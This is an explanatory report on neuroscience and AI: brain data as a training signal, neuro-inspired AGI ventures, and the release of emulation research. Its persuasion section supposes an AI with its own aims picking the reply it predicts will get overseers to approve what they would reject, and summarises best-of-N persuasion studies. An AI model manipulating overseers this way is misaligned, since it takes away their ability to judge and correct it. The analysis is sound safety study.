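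Mineault and colleagues ran simulations to compare the two methods. In place of a brain, they used an artificial network that was already robust, and trained a second network to copy its internal activity. On a simple recognition task with altered inputs and little training data, the second network got 62 per cent right, compared with 45 per cent after ordinary training and 68 per cent after adversarial training. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone, a gain the team thought a developer could match by roughly doubling the computing power. In a separate test with more realistic images, the benefit of copying shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the activity. This is discouraging for the method because brain recordings are noisy, although better recordings could change the result.

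The largest recent comparison is by Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, who tested more than 600 vision models against eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. They measured how well each model's internal activity predicted the brain's. In slightly simplified form, the scores followed the curve

S = E − A × X^(−α)

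where S is the score, X is the amount of training data or computing power, and A and α are constants. As X grows, S approaches a ceiling, E. So a larger and better trained vision model resembles the brain more closely up to a point, and then the resemblance levels off. Further training on brain recordings raised most scores moderately, and the benefit was still growing at the largest dataset sizes.

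Gokce and colleagues also found that the value of a brain-like design depended on how much data a model had. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex, scored well on similarity to the brain after very little training, while transformers scored poorly. With enough data, transformers could overtake it. These scores do not measure skill at recognising images, but they fit the view that borrowing from biology helps most when data is scarce.

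Resemblance to the brain has evidently not driven progress in computer vision. Mineault and colleagues looked at Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely vision models match brain recordings, and found that scores had been flat for about six years. Image recognition improved a great deal over the same period.

### The price of brain data

Mineault and colleagues compare brain data with other data by how much information each provides per second and per dollar. They cite one estimate that people convey at most about 10 bits per second through a wide range of behaviour, and another that speech conveys 39. The best fMRI result in their survey was about 7 bits per second. Electrodes inside the brain reached about 13, but they require surgery.

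Suppose an hour of fMRI costs $600 and an hour of a crowdworker's time costs $15 (both figures are invented). At 7 bits per second for the scanner and 10 for the worker, each bit from the scanner would cost about 57 times as much. Developers would pay that only for information they couldn't get by asking people. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large AI models directly on human brain data, and any such plan would have to overcome this difference in cost.

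Brain data might capture information that people can't easily report, such as how they make a moral judgment or notice that a driver is about to swerve. This would be the most valuable brain data for safety, but the evidence for it is the weakest. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues wrote that nobody had clearly demonstrated a use of brain data for fine-tuning that was directly relevant to AI safety. They mention one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI scans of people making moral decisions, which showed no benefit, perhaps because the dataset was too small.

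On present evidence, training on brain recordings can improve small models a little. In the two most direct comparisons with cheaper methods, it worked as well as training on a text model's activity for speech tasks and, in simulation, worse than adversarial training for image tasks. None of these experiments involved a leading AI model. They used recordings as a training signal, so they don't test whether a learning rule discovered in the brain would help AI.

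### The case for using neuroscience to make AI safe

Despite these results, Mineault and colleagues think neuroscience could contribute a good deal to AI safety. Their roadmap has 14 authors, including Zanichelli, Marblestone and Payne, whose other work has come up in earlier sections. It starts from the observation that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely and cooperate. The roadmap accepts that people also fight wars and manipulate each other, and therefore recommends copying selected features of the brain. It evaluates seven proposals:

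| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Model the senses and copy their robustness | Brain data makes unprotected image models more robust, but ordinary defences seem to work better |
| Train models of whole animals on brain activity and behaviour, and give them virtual bodies | Mostly indirect: language models gained many abilities by imitating people |
| Build biologically detailed brain simulations | Participants at a workshop rated emulation as potentially the most useful approach and the least feasible |
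| Write programs that reason as psychologists think people do | Small models of particular tasks; larger ones need new data and software |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Some gains for speech, none yet for moral decisions |
| Work out the goals and rewards the brain learns from | Good results in songbirds and flies, but no reliable method for people |
| Use neuroscientists' methods to study AI models | AI researchers already use several of them |

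The last proposal has the best record. Neuroscientists developed ways to describe the activity of many neurons in terms of a few active components at a time. AI researchers now use a similar technique, the sparse autoencoder, to find interpretable features inside language models. Anthropic used one such feature to make a version of Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The same approach might help developers find and suppress deception. But it needs no new brain data, and Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas.

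The sixth proposal overlaps with Byrnes's plan to study the brain's innate drives. The songbird research shows what success could look like. A young bird memorises an adult's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when its own song sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. Researchers have traced some of the circuits that make this comparison. In people, though, researchers often can't tell from recordings which goal the brain has, because different goals fit the recordings equally well. For example, a language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain responses to podcasts.

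Mineault and colleagues recognize that this work could also make AI more powerful, and they say they prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". But when they evaluate fine-tuning and inferring the brain's goals, they don't estimate how much either would speed up AI. It is also hard to separate improvements in safety from improvements in capability. An image system that is difficult to fool is safer, but it is also more useful in products and weapons. One of their suggestions is to fine-tune a reasoning model to follow the thought processes of people working on hard problems. If that worked, it would probably make the model better at solving hard problems.

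They also want much more brain data. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every five years, and they recommend funding to shorten the doubling time to two years. They also recommend simulating the whole mouse cortex, though with very simplified neurons. Benson-Tilsen would object to this simulation in particular, since an enlarged and retrained mouse cortex is one of the things he fears.

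### Neural democratisation

Michael Bain and Allan McCay suggest that better neurotechnology will produce more data and better models of the brain, which AI researchers could use to build human-like systems that need fewer examples and less energy. That would lower the cost of developing the most advanced AI, so more companies and countries could develop it and regulators would have more developers to watch. Bain and McCay call this hypothesis the "neural democratisation of AI". They first published it in 2024, and McCay (2026) summarises it.

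Fine-tuning a model on brain scans doesn't make it cheaper to build, because the developer still has to start with a model trained in the usual way. McCay mentions Short and colleagues' experiment as an early sign of brain data entering AI. The experiment made a model slightly more accurate but didn't reduce the cost of building one. The hypothesis depends on somebody finding a more efficient way to learn, which none of the experiments above tried to do.

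Suppose a discovery from brain data cut the cost of training a leading model from $1 billion to $10 million (invented figures). Many more organisations could then afford to build that model. The richest companies could use the same discovery to train a far larger one, so they might stay well ahead. But if the original model was already dangerous, their lead would matter little to a regulator, because many more organisations could now build a dangerous model.

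Brain research would lead to more developers of advanced AI only if the discovery also spread. A company could keep its method secret, or the method might run well only on special chips that a few manufacturers can make. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on who makes the discovery and whether they publish it.

### Flourish and Astera

Two well-funded organisations are now looking for the brain's algorithms. The neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded one of them, the startup Flourish, in 2025. Deutscher reports that Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. It plans to open a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, the small repeating units of the cortex.

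Flourish's main stated aim is to save energy. The company says an AI chip uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain, and it hopes to cut that more than tenfold. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run it. Such a model could reach a very large number of users without showing any of them how to build another.

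Astera, a nonprofit institute funded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, is explicitly trying to build AGI. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the effort more than $1 billion over the next decade. Dileep George, who leads it, came from Google DeepMind. His team will work closely with Astera's neuroscience division under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain perceives. McCaleb hopes that discoveries about the brain will suggest AI designs, and that problems in building AI will suggest new experiments.

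McCaleb presents this partly as safety work. He argues that commercial AI companies have concentrated on one approach without solving alignment, and that systems based on biological principles might be more naturally aligned with how people think. Bostrom and Eth expected the opposite from AI that only partly resembles a brain. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists research questions about continuous learning, planning, models of the world and the efficiency of the cortex. In Byrnes's terms, these questions mostly concern the learning subsystem, as does Flourish's interest in cortical columns. Neither organisation's stated programme includes much work on the drives that Byrnes thinks researchers should understand first.

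Astera and Flourish may differ in how openly they publish. McCaleb says the AGI work will follow Astera's commitment to open science, because distributed work serves progress on AGI better than "locking insights away". Astera also says its teams don't have to publish results, which presumably means they are free from the usual academic pressure, not that they will keep discoveries secret. Openly publishing a learning rule is the clearest way for Bain and McCay's scenario to come true. Deutscher's article doesn't mention any plans by Flourish to publish, and a startup with investors has a reason to protect anything valuable.

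Deutscher and McCaleb report no results from either programme yet. McCaleb's best precedent is George's earlier work at Vicarious, where a brain-inspired system solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, after seeing about as few examples as a person would need. This was an achievement in learning from little data, but the system never became a standard part of AI, and conventional networks went on to solve much harder visual problems by training on more data.

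The investment shows that some rich and well-informed people think AI developers can still learn from the brain, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right. Investors in Flourish could profit from cheaper computing even if the company never builds a more intelligent system, and a venture fund can afford to back several failures for each success.

If Flourish spends its money over five years, the two programmes together will spend about $200 million a year. By Binder's figures, that is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of annual spending on AI research, but 5 to 10 per cent of spending on the neuroscience most relevant to AI. An amount that is modest for an AI company could therefore noticeably change how many people are looking for the brain's learning rules.

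## Whether models of people would give AI control over them

Brain data has so far done little to make AI systems more capable, but it might make them more dangerous by helping them influence people.

### From prediction to control

Suppose an AI system has a model that estimates how likely a particular person is to respond to a message in a certain way, such as by voting for a candidate or approving a request. The system can write many messages, run each through the model, and send the one most likely to get the desired response, according to those estimates. A campaign could use this method on voters, and a lobbyist could use it on an official. An AI system with its own aims could use it to get its overseers to approve something they would reject if they understood it.

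If the real and predicted effects of the messages roughly follow bell curves, the benefit of choosing the best of N messages over picking one at random is about

gain = ρ × σ × m(N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the messages' real effects, or how much they differ in persuasiveness. ρ is the correlation between predicted and real effects, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. The last term is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 messages and 3.24 for 1,000.

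If σ is 3 percentage points and ρ is 0.3 (both invented figures), choosing the best of 12 messages adds about 1.5 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 adds about 2.9. Choosing from only 12 with a model twice as accurate (ρ = 0.6) also adds about 2.9 points. Since considering more messages soon brings diminishing returns, a persuader would have good reason to want a better model, and brain data might provide one.

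However, accurate prediction gives an AI control over people only if some available message would sway them. A perfect model of a committed voter might predict only that every message will fail. A long search for persuasive messages also tends to pick out ones whose effect the model overestimates, especially if they are unlike anything in its training data.

### Keeping models of people out of AI

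In February 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) published *Thoughts on Human Models*. They urged safety researchers to put more work into AI systems that don't model people at all.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern was that modelling people would make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, and the design looks good to the engineers who review it. If the system models transport but not engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what engineers approve of, it may have found a bad design whose flaws they can't detect. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is no longer good evidence of knowledge.

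Leaving out human models would reduce this problem but not remove it. Developers will still reject designs that look bad and adjust the system until its designs look good, which favours systems whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when somebody reviews a result, not throughout the system's own search.

Knowledge of people could also make software bugs more harmful. A system that pursues the opposite of its intended goal is more worrying if the goal was to make people happy than if it was to solve puzzles. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind when a bug reversed the sign of the reward while it was training GPT-2 on people's ratings. OpenAI had told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that. The developers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

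Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". Garrabrant later explained that he mainly meant that the two are hard to tell apart from outside. He thought inspectors might eventually distinguish a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people, but he saw no hope of their distinguishing a system that models its overseers to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

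Critics thought this advice would be very hard to follow. A system needs a lot of information about what people want before it can do much for them, and that information amounts to a model of people. A developer who left it out would have a less useful product than its competitors. One critic thought the research would matter mainly if one developer were far ahead of the rest, or if all developers agreed to hold back. Another reader doubted that the aim made sense, because almost every concept an AI might use, outside fundamental physics, already reflects human interests.

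Another objection was that people need to oversee how an AI reasons as well as what it produces, and their feedback inevitably teaches the AI something about them. Giving up that feedback could be more dangerous than letting the AI learn about people from it. The critic who raised this agreed that it would be safer to direct AI towards tasks like physics and engineering than towards sales and marketing. Kumar and Garrabrant had acknowledged many of the difficulties and didn't present their arguments as decisive.

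AI has since developed in the way they hoped to avoid. They suggested that a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. The leading systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then from people's judgments of their answers. This training already gives them a lot of information about people, so the question now is how much brain data would add.

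### What current models of people predict

Meta's TRIBE v2 is an encoding model that predicts a person's fMRI response to video, sound and text. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and links to its weights, which anyone can download. The paper reports using 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people, but this total combines training and test data. The main training set was 452 hours of scans from 25 people. The other 695 people mostly served to test whether the model worked on new people.

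TRIBE v2 predicted brain responses fairly well. In the test dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. That accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation, and the correlation was twice that between a typical participant's own scan and the group average. The model also reproduced some classic findings, such as which areas respond most to faces or to written words. The team could adapt it to a new person using up to an hour of their scans. Accuracy was still rising as the team added training data.

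None of this lets an AI predict what the person will do next. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't represent it as producing behaviour.

The model Centaur predicts behaviour directly. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. Training took about five days on a single AI chip. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

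The team tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen, using the negative log-likelihood

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(choice made)

where T is the number of choices and p is the probability that the model gave to what the person actually chose. A lower L is better, and e^(−L) turns it back into a typical probability.

| Model | L | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
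| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur is clearly better than the alternatives, but it is far from reading minds, and ordinary Llama already did about as well as the specialised models. Although Centaur's training included no brain data, its internal activity predicted fMRI scans of people making choices better than Llama's did. This suggests that behavioural data, which is much cheaper to collect than scans, contains some of the same information.

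Predicting someone's next choice is easier than imitating the person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with the rates swapping halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will usually be right, because people seldom switch machines. But if the model plays the game itself, it may never switch.

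Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues let it respond to its own earlier choices instead of a person's, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training did better. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur didn't. In a third, where the task was to sort cards by a hidden rule that changes, it made many more errors than people do. But Binz and colleagues, using a different measure, had found that Centaur explored about as much as people in the second task. And in the slot machine test, Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a simple learning model rather than with human data.

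These failures matter less for persuasion than they might seem to. A chatbot receives each real reply before choosing its next message, so it needs only the kind of prediction that Centaur is good at. To plan a long campaign, it would have to simulate the person's side of the conversation, and small errors would accumulate. Choosing between slot machines is also quite unlike deciding how to vote, so results from one may not apply to the other.

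Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) says the model predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that it resembles people in its outputs more than in how it reaches them. These are serious problems for a theory of the mind, but a manipulator needs only useful predictions.

### Driving a chosen brain response

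Experimenters have already used encoding models to search for inputs that produce a chosen brain response. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019) with neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. They showed animals ordinary images, matched the recorded neurons to parts of an artificial vision network, and used the network to design new images that should make a chosen neuron fire as much as possible.

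According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the neurons were about 40 per cent more active for these images than for natural ones. For most of the neurons tested, the team could also raise one neuron's activity with little effect on its neighbours. But the model predicted responses to the designed images with only about 54 per cent accuracy, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones. A persuader using a model of a person could expect a similar loss of accuracy when searching far beyond ordinary messages.

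The method also works on people reading sentences. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They trained a model, built on a version of GPT-2, to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the brain's language areas. Then they ran about 1.8 million other sentences through the model and chose the 250 with the highest predicted activation and the 250 with the lowest.

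In three new people, the first set produced responses 86 per cent higher than ordinary sentences did, and the second set produced responses 98 per cent lower. In a second experiment, which presented each kind of sentence in blocks to four more people, the increase was 13 per cent and the decrease was 57 per cent. These samples are tiny, but the effects were in the same direction both times, and the readers had played no part in training the model.

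The sentences show how far this is from persuasion. For example, "Turin loves me not, nor will" strongly activated the language areas, while "We were sitting on the couch" barely activated them. The team found that the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. Someone who used this model to write political advertisements would get odd sentences that gave readers no reason to believe them.

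A model of brain areas involved in emotion might be more useful to a manipulator. Bashivan told MIT News that a good model of the neurons involved in feelings could help doctors treat mood disorders. His team planned to move on to an area that feeds into the amygdala, which helps process emotion. The same model could presumably help a manipulator make viewers anxious. But anxious people don't all make the same decision, so the manipulator would also have to know what each person does when anxious.

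One study has looked for a direct link between predicted brain activity and behaviour. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) used the first version of TRIBE to predict the brain's response to the opening minute of YouTube videos. The study combined the predictions for 20,484 points on the cortex into a single number for each second,

e = √(average of the squared predictions)

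and compared it with how often viewers replayed each moment. The number did not predict replays. This doesn't rule out a link with some other feature of the predicted activity, but it does show that a strong overall response isn't the same as interest.

### Persuasion by models trained on text

Chatbots can already persuade people without any brain data. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le compared four leading models from mid-2025 with human persuaders in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In their first study, of 12,988 people, the AI models changed opinions by an average of 0.203 scale points, about one and a half times the human persuaders' average of 0.135.

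*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the method described at the start of this section. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, a chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most.

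For open models, this selection added 2.3 percentage points to the average change in opinion. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o that was far more expensive to build. For the leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, so choosing among them helps less. If so, σ in the formula above is smaller for these models, and a more accurate predictor would not increase it.

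The experiments also measured how much more persuasive chatbots became when they had information about the participant. Some chatbots received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. Personalizing replies with this information added 0.43 points on average across all the methods, and no method added more than one point. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, though many of those claims were wrong.

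Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of the methods they tested would change opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. About 30 per cent of the chatbot's factual claims would be inaccurate with that combination. In an earlier part of the study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change remained a month later.

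These effects are large for a conversation of about nine minutes, but they are well short of control. The weak effect of personal information is some evidence that a detailed model of an individual would not make an AI irresistible. A brain scan might reveal things that a questionnaire can't, but nobody has shown that they would help to persuade anyone.

Changing someone's opinion also doesn't reliably change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on opinions and on signatures were almost uncorrelated, and concentrating on facts, the approach that changed opinions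 most, was the least effective at getting signatures.

The reason seems to be that the chatbots influenced different people in each case. Opinions changed mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. A model that predicts people's beliefs would therefore be a poor guide for someone trying to get them to act. A model that predicts brain responses is at least one step further from action, since the responses would have to predict either the belief or the action. Signing a petition is also a small commitment, so the effect might not carry over to bigger decisions.

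### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more realistic situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. In a side experiment, the researchers asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot and instructed some of the chatbots to give a favourable view of it.

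| How the chatbot tried to persuade | Change in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| Favourable answers in a conversation the team had asked people to have about social media | 0.17 |
| Eight weeks of occasional remarks about basic income | 0.034 |

In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of remarks by about one. The hidden campaign had few chances to work, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more mentions, 40 per cent of users never saw one. Users who were likely to get more of these remarks did get more, but were no more persuaded. The group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing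 to keep using it.

This is good news about voters. A better model of the brain wouldn't make people talk about politics more often, and it is unclear how much more persuasive it could make a passing remark. But small effects can matter in a close election, and a company that trained an AI model specifically for hidden persuasion might sway more people than one that only changed the model's instructions.

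The results are less reassuring about overseers and officials. A safety researcher who asks an AI system whether its own code is safe has already raised the subject, and may do so every day. The same is true of an official who uses a chatbot to prepare for a decision. Their situation is closer to the social media experiment, in which slanted answers had about half the effect of open persuasion and still had some effect three weeks later. But overseers know more about the subject than a typical survey participant, can check claims with other tools, and usually work with colleagues. None of these studies tested people like them, or an AI system pursuing its own aims.

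### What would show that brain data helps

The persuasion experiments show that brain data isn't necessary for persuasion, and that it would have to improve on methods that already work. They can't show that such data is useless, because none of them compared a system that used it with one that didn't.

Predicted brain activity may also add little, because TRIBE v2 calculates it from the message and so can't add information that the message didn't already contain. The prediction might still make the useful features easier to learn, but that would help most when a persuader has few real conversations to learn from, and Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 56,000. Scanning the person being persuaded, or measuring their reactions with a headset during the conversation, would add new information, but the persuader would first have to get them into the scanner or headset.

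A direct test could reuse the method of choosing the best of 20 replies. The same chatbot would write the replies for every participant, and only the model that chose among them would differ.

| What the choosing model learns from | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Past conversations and how much they changed opinions | how well the method works without brain data |
| The same conversations, plus brain responses to the messages | whether brain data adds anything |
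| The same conversations, plus brain responses matched to the wrong messages | whether any benefit really comes from the brain data |
| More conversations, bought for what the scans cost | whether brain data is worth its price |

The researchers would need to randomly assign new participants to the four versions and measure their opinions and real actions, both immediately and a month later. Brain data would meaningfully add persuasive power only if the second version were more persuasive than each of the other three.

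The test would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points between two versions, each needs about

n = 15.7 × s² / d²

participants, where s is the standard deviation of people's final opinions after allowing for where they started. If s is 20 points (an invented figure), about 1,600 people per version would be enough to detect a 2-point benefit, roughly what the choosing model itself added for open models. Detecting a benefit as small as the 0.43 points from personal information would take about 34,000 per version. A study of moderate size could therefore rule out a large effect, but not a small one.

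Researchers could start with a much cheaper test. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their replication materials, and TRIBE v2 is free to download, so a team could run the messages from old conversations through TRIBE v2 and see whether the predicted brain responses improve a text model's estimates of which messages changed people's minds. If they don't, there would be little reason to run the larger experiment with predicted responses, though real scans might still improve the estimates. If they do, the team would have a slightly better tool for persuasion and would have to decide whether to publish it.

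## Proposals for secrecy, openness and selective release

Anyone who collects brain data or builds a working brain model has to decide how much of it to publish. People who worry about AI have proposed sharing everything, keeping a project secret until it succeeds, releasing only what helps with safety, and making some of the research socially unacceptable. They disagree mainly about who would misuse the results and whether anyone could stop them.

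### Open methods and secure computers

The main case for openness comes from *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), by Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. They examined whether emulation could be catastrophic and which policies might make it safer, and concluded that the danger probably depends on the order of earlier discoveries and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

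They think emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, shows how this could work. An emulation needs a scan, the knowledge to turn the scan into a running model, and enough computing power. It can't arrive until the last of these is ready:

T = max(T scan, T knowledge, T hardware)

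Suppose hardware comes last. Let C be the computing power an emulation needs, B the project's budget, and M the computing power that a dollar buys. The project succeeds when M × B = C, so at that moment the number of emulations a million dollars can run is

$1 million × M / C = $1 million / B

Sandberg assumed that running one emulation would cost between $1 million and $1 billion, so $1 million would run at most one and possibly only a thousandth of one. People would also have plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would work while a human one was still too expensive.

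If the scan or the knowledge comes last, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose the hardware to run one emulation cost $100 million 20 years before the breakthrough, and computing power per dollar has doubled every two years since. A million dollars would then run about ten emulations instead of a hundredth of one, or fewer at very high speed. The breakthrough could also come after the field had seemed stuck for decades and few people were still paying attention. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom also thinks the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling are ready affects how much warning people get.

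Sandberg ran 100,000 random scenarios. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56 per cent of them, knowledge in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When he used an older dataset on computer prices, knowledge was last in 51 per cent. He warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses, so they are weak evidence about which order to expect.

Zanichelli and colleagues more recently found good data to be scarcer than computing power. This suggests the more dangerous order, in which the hardware is ready before the data. But there is not yet a large surplus of hardware for running detailed models. Binder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one human emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. This high cost supports Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for emulations to arrive early, but it fits poorly with the emulation-first plan, which relies on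 very fast emulations.

Slow hardware could also suddenly get much faster if brain simulation became a large business and manufacturers designed chips for it. But they would probably do this only after someone had found a profitable use for slow emulations, which would give some warning.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They are less sure of this and say it depends more on the scenario. One possible reason comes from Sandberg's model. If scanning comes last, a project may have only a few scans and make many copies of each. If laboratories have already scanned many people when researchers solve the modelling problem, emulations of many different people could start running at about the same time, which would presumably make it harder for copies of one person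 to take over. But stored scans would be just as useful to an AI developer who worked out the brain's learning rules and wanted something to run them on.

Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness depends on computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if the owners of computers can control who uses them, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time is easy to steal. Likewise, they think open technology makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. This is plausible, because open code lets outsiders find mistakes and stops one group from having sole control, but a thief could also use it to run a stolen copy of a person. They think some arguments favour the more hopeful case, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and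 open-source software.

A year later, Eckersley was pessimistic about the security of existing computers. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he said that truly secure systems would require rebuilding hardware from the ground up, though other researchers disagreed. Most devices leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions. They also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has thoroughly re-engineered against modern attacks. He knew of no credible plan for a secure version of the chip that connects a mobile phone to its network.

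AI has since made both attack and defence faster. By late 2026, AI systems could find and repair serious flaws in software and write computer-checked proofs that a program was free of certain errors. A project that built its software with these tools could be much more secure than anything available in 2014. But a proof about a program doesn't cover what the chip reveals through its power use, and old machines stay in service long after their faults are known. The condition therefore looks achievable for a few purpose-built data centres, though not for computers in general. Securing a few data centres may be enough while a human emulation needs 10,000 chips or more. If later models ran on much less hardware, millions of poorly defended machines would matter too.

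However, secure computers would not prevent the harm that Benson-Tilsen fears, because an AI company could read about a learning rule and try it on its own chips without breaking into any computer. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition concerns the theft of emulations and computing power, so it doesn't settle whether openness would speed up brain-inspired AI.

Openness would also let more people modify emulations. Someone could make thousands of slightly altered copies of a person, keep the most intelligent and repeat the process. Since nobody would know exactly what the alterations did, the copies' values could drift. It would be safer to go slowly, giving each generation time to study the problem, or to stop after a modest improvement. But everyone with the technology would have to show the same restraint, and the people most willing to create and delete thousands of damaged copies might be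 the least cautious. This is an argument for strict regulation or a single owner, though the latter would bring back the danger of concentrated power.

### Sealed projects

Benson-Tilsen has considered whether one large, well-funded project could keep all its work secret until it had emulated a human, so that AI developers would learn nothing from its partial results. He finds this rather implausible, because a human emulation would be by far the most complex structure people had ever made and would take many years to build. In that time, staff would leave and take their knowledge with them. Outsiders could also learn a lot just from hearing that a method worked, since they would know it was worth reinventing.

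The size of the project makes this much worse. If each of n people has a chance q of leaking something important in any year, the chance that nothing leaks in t years is

(1 − q)^(n × t)

If 200 people worked on a project for ten years and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the work in any given year (all invented figures), the project would have only about a 14 per cent chance of avoiding a leak. A team of 20 would have an 82 per cent chance, but probably couldn't build a human emulation. Real leaks aren't independent, and many would reveal only part of the work, so this calculation shows only how quickly the odds worsen as a project grows.

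Insecure computers would also be a problem for a secret project. If they make the technology dangerous to publish, they also make it easy to steal, and a thief is unlikely to follow the project's safety rules. So Eckersley and Sandberg's pessimistic case is an argument against openness but not a strong argument for secrecy.

The project would also have to resist using its own data during the years, perhaps decades, when it had scanned only animals. In a LessWrong discussion of emulation and AI, one commenter expected AI developers to train networks to imitate the recorded activity and connections, and to get much more capable AI long before anyone completed an emulation. A sealed project could forbid this, but its funders would have to give up income and its scientists would have to give up publications. The project would also lose the help of outside experts, which might make an already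 difficult problem impossible.

Benson-Tilsen thinks a sealed project would be more feasible if another group had already discovered the brain's main algorithms. The project might then finish the remaining work before much leaked. Otherwise, it would have to maintain secrecy through nearly all the years in which partial results were dangerous.

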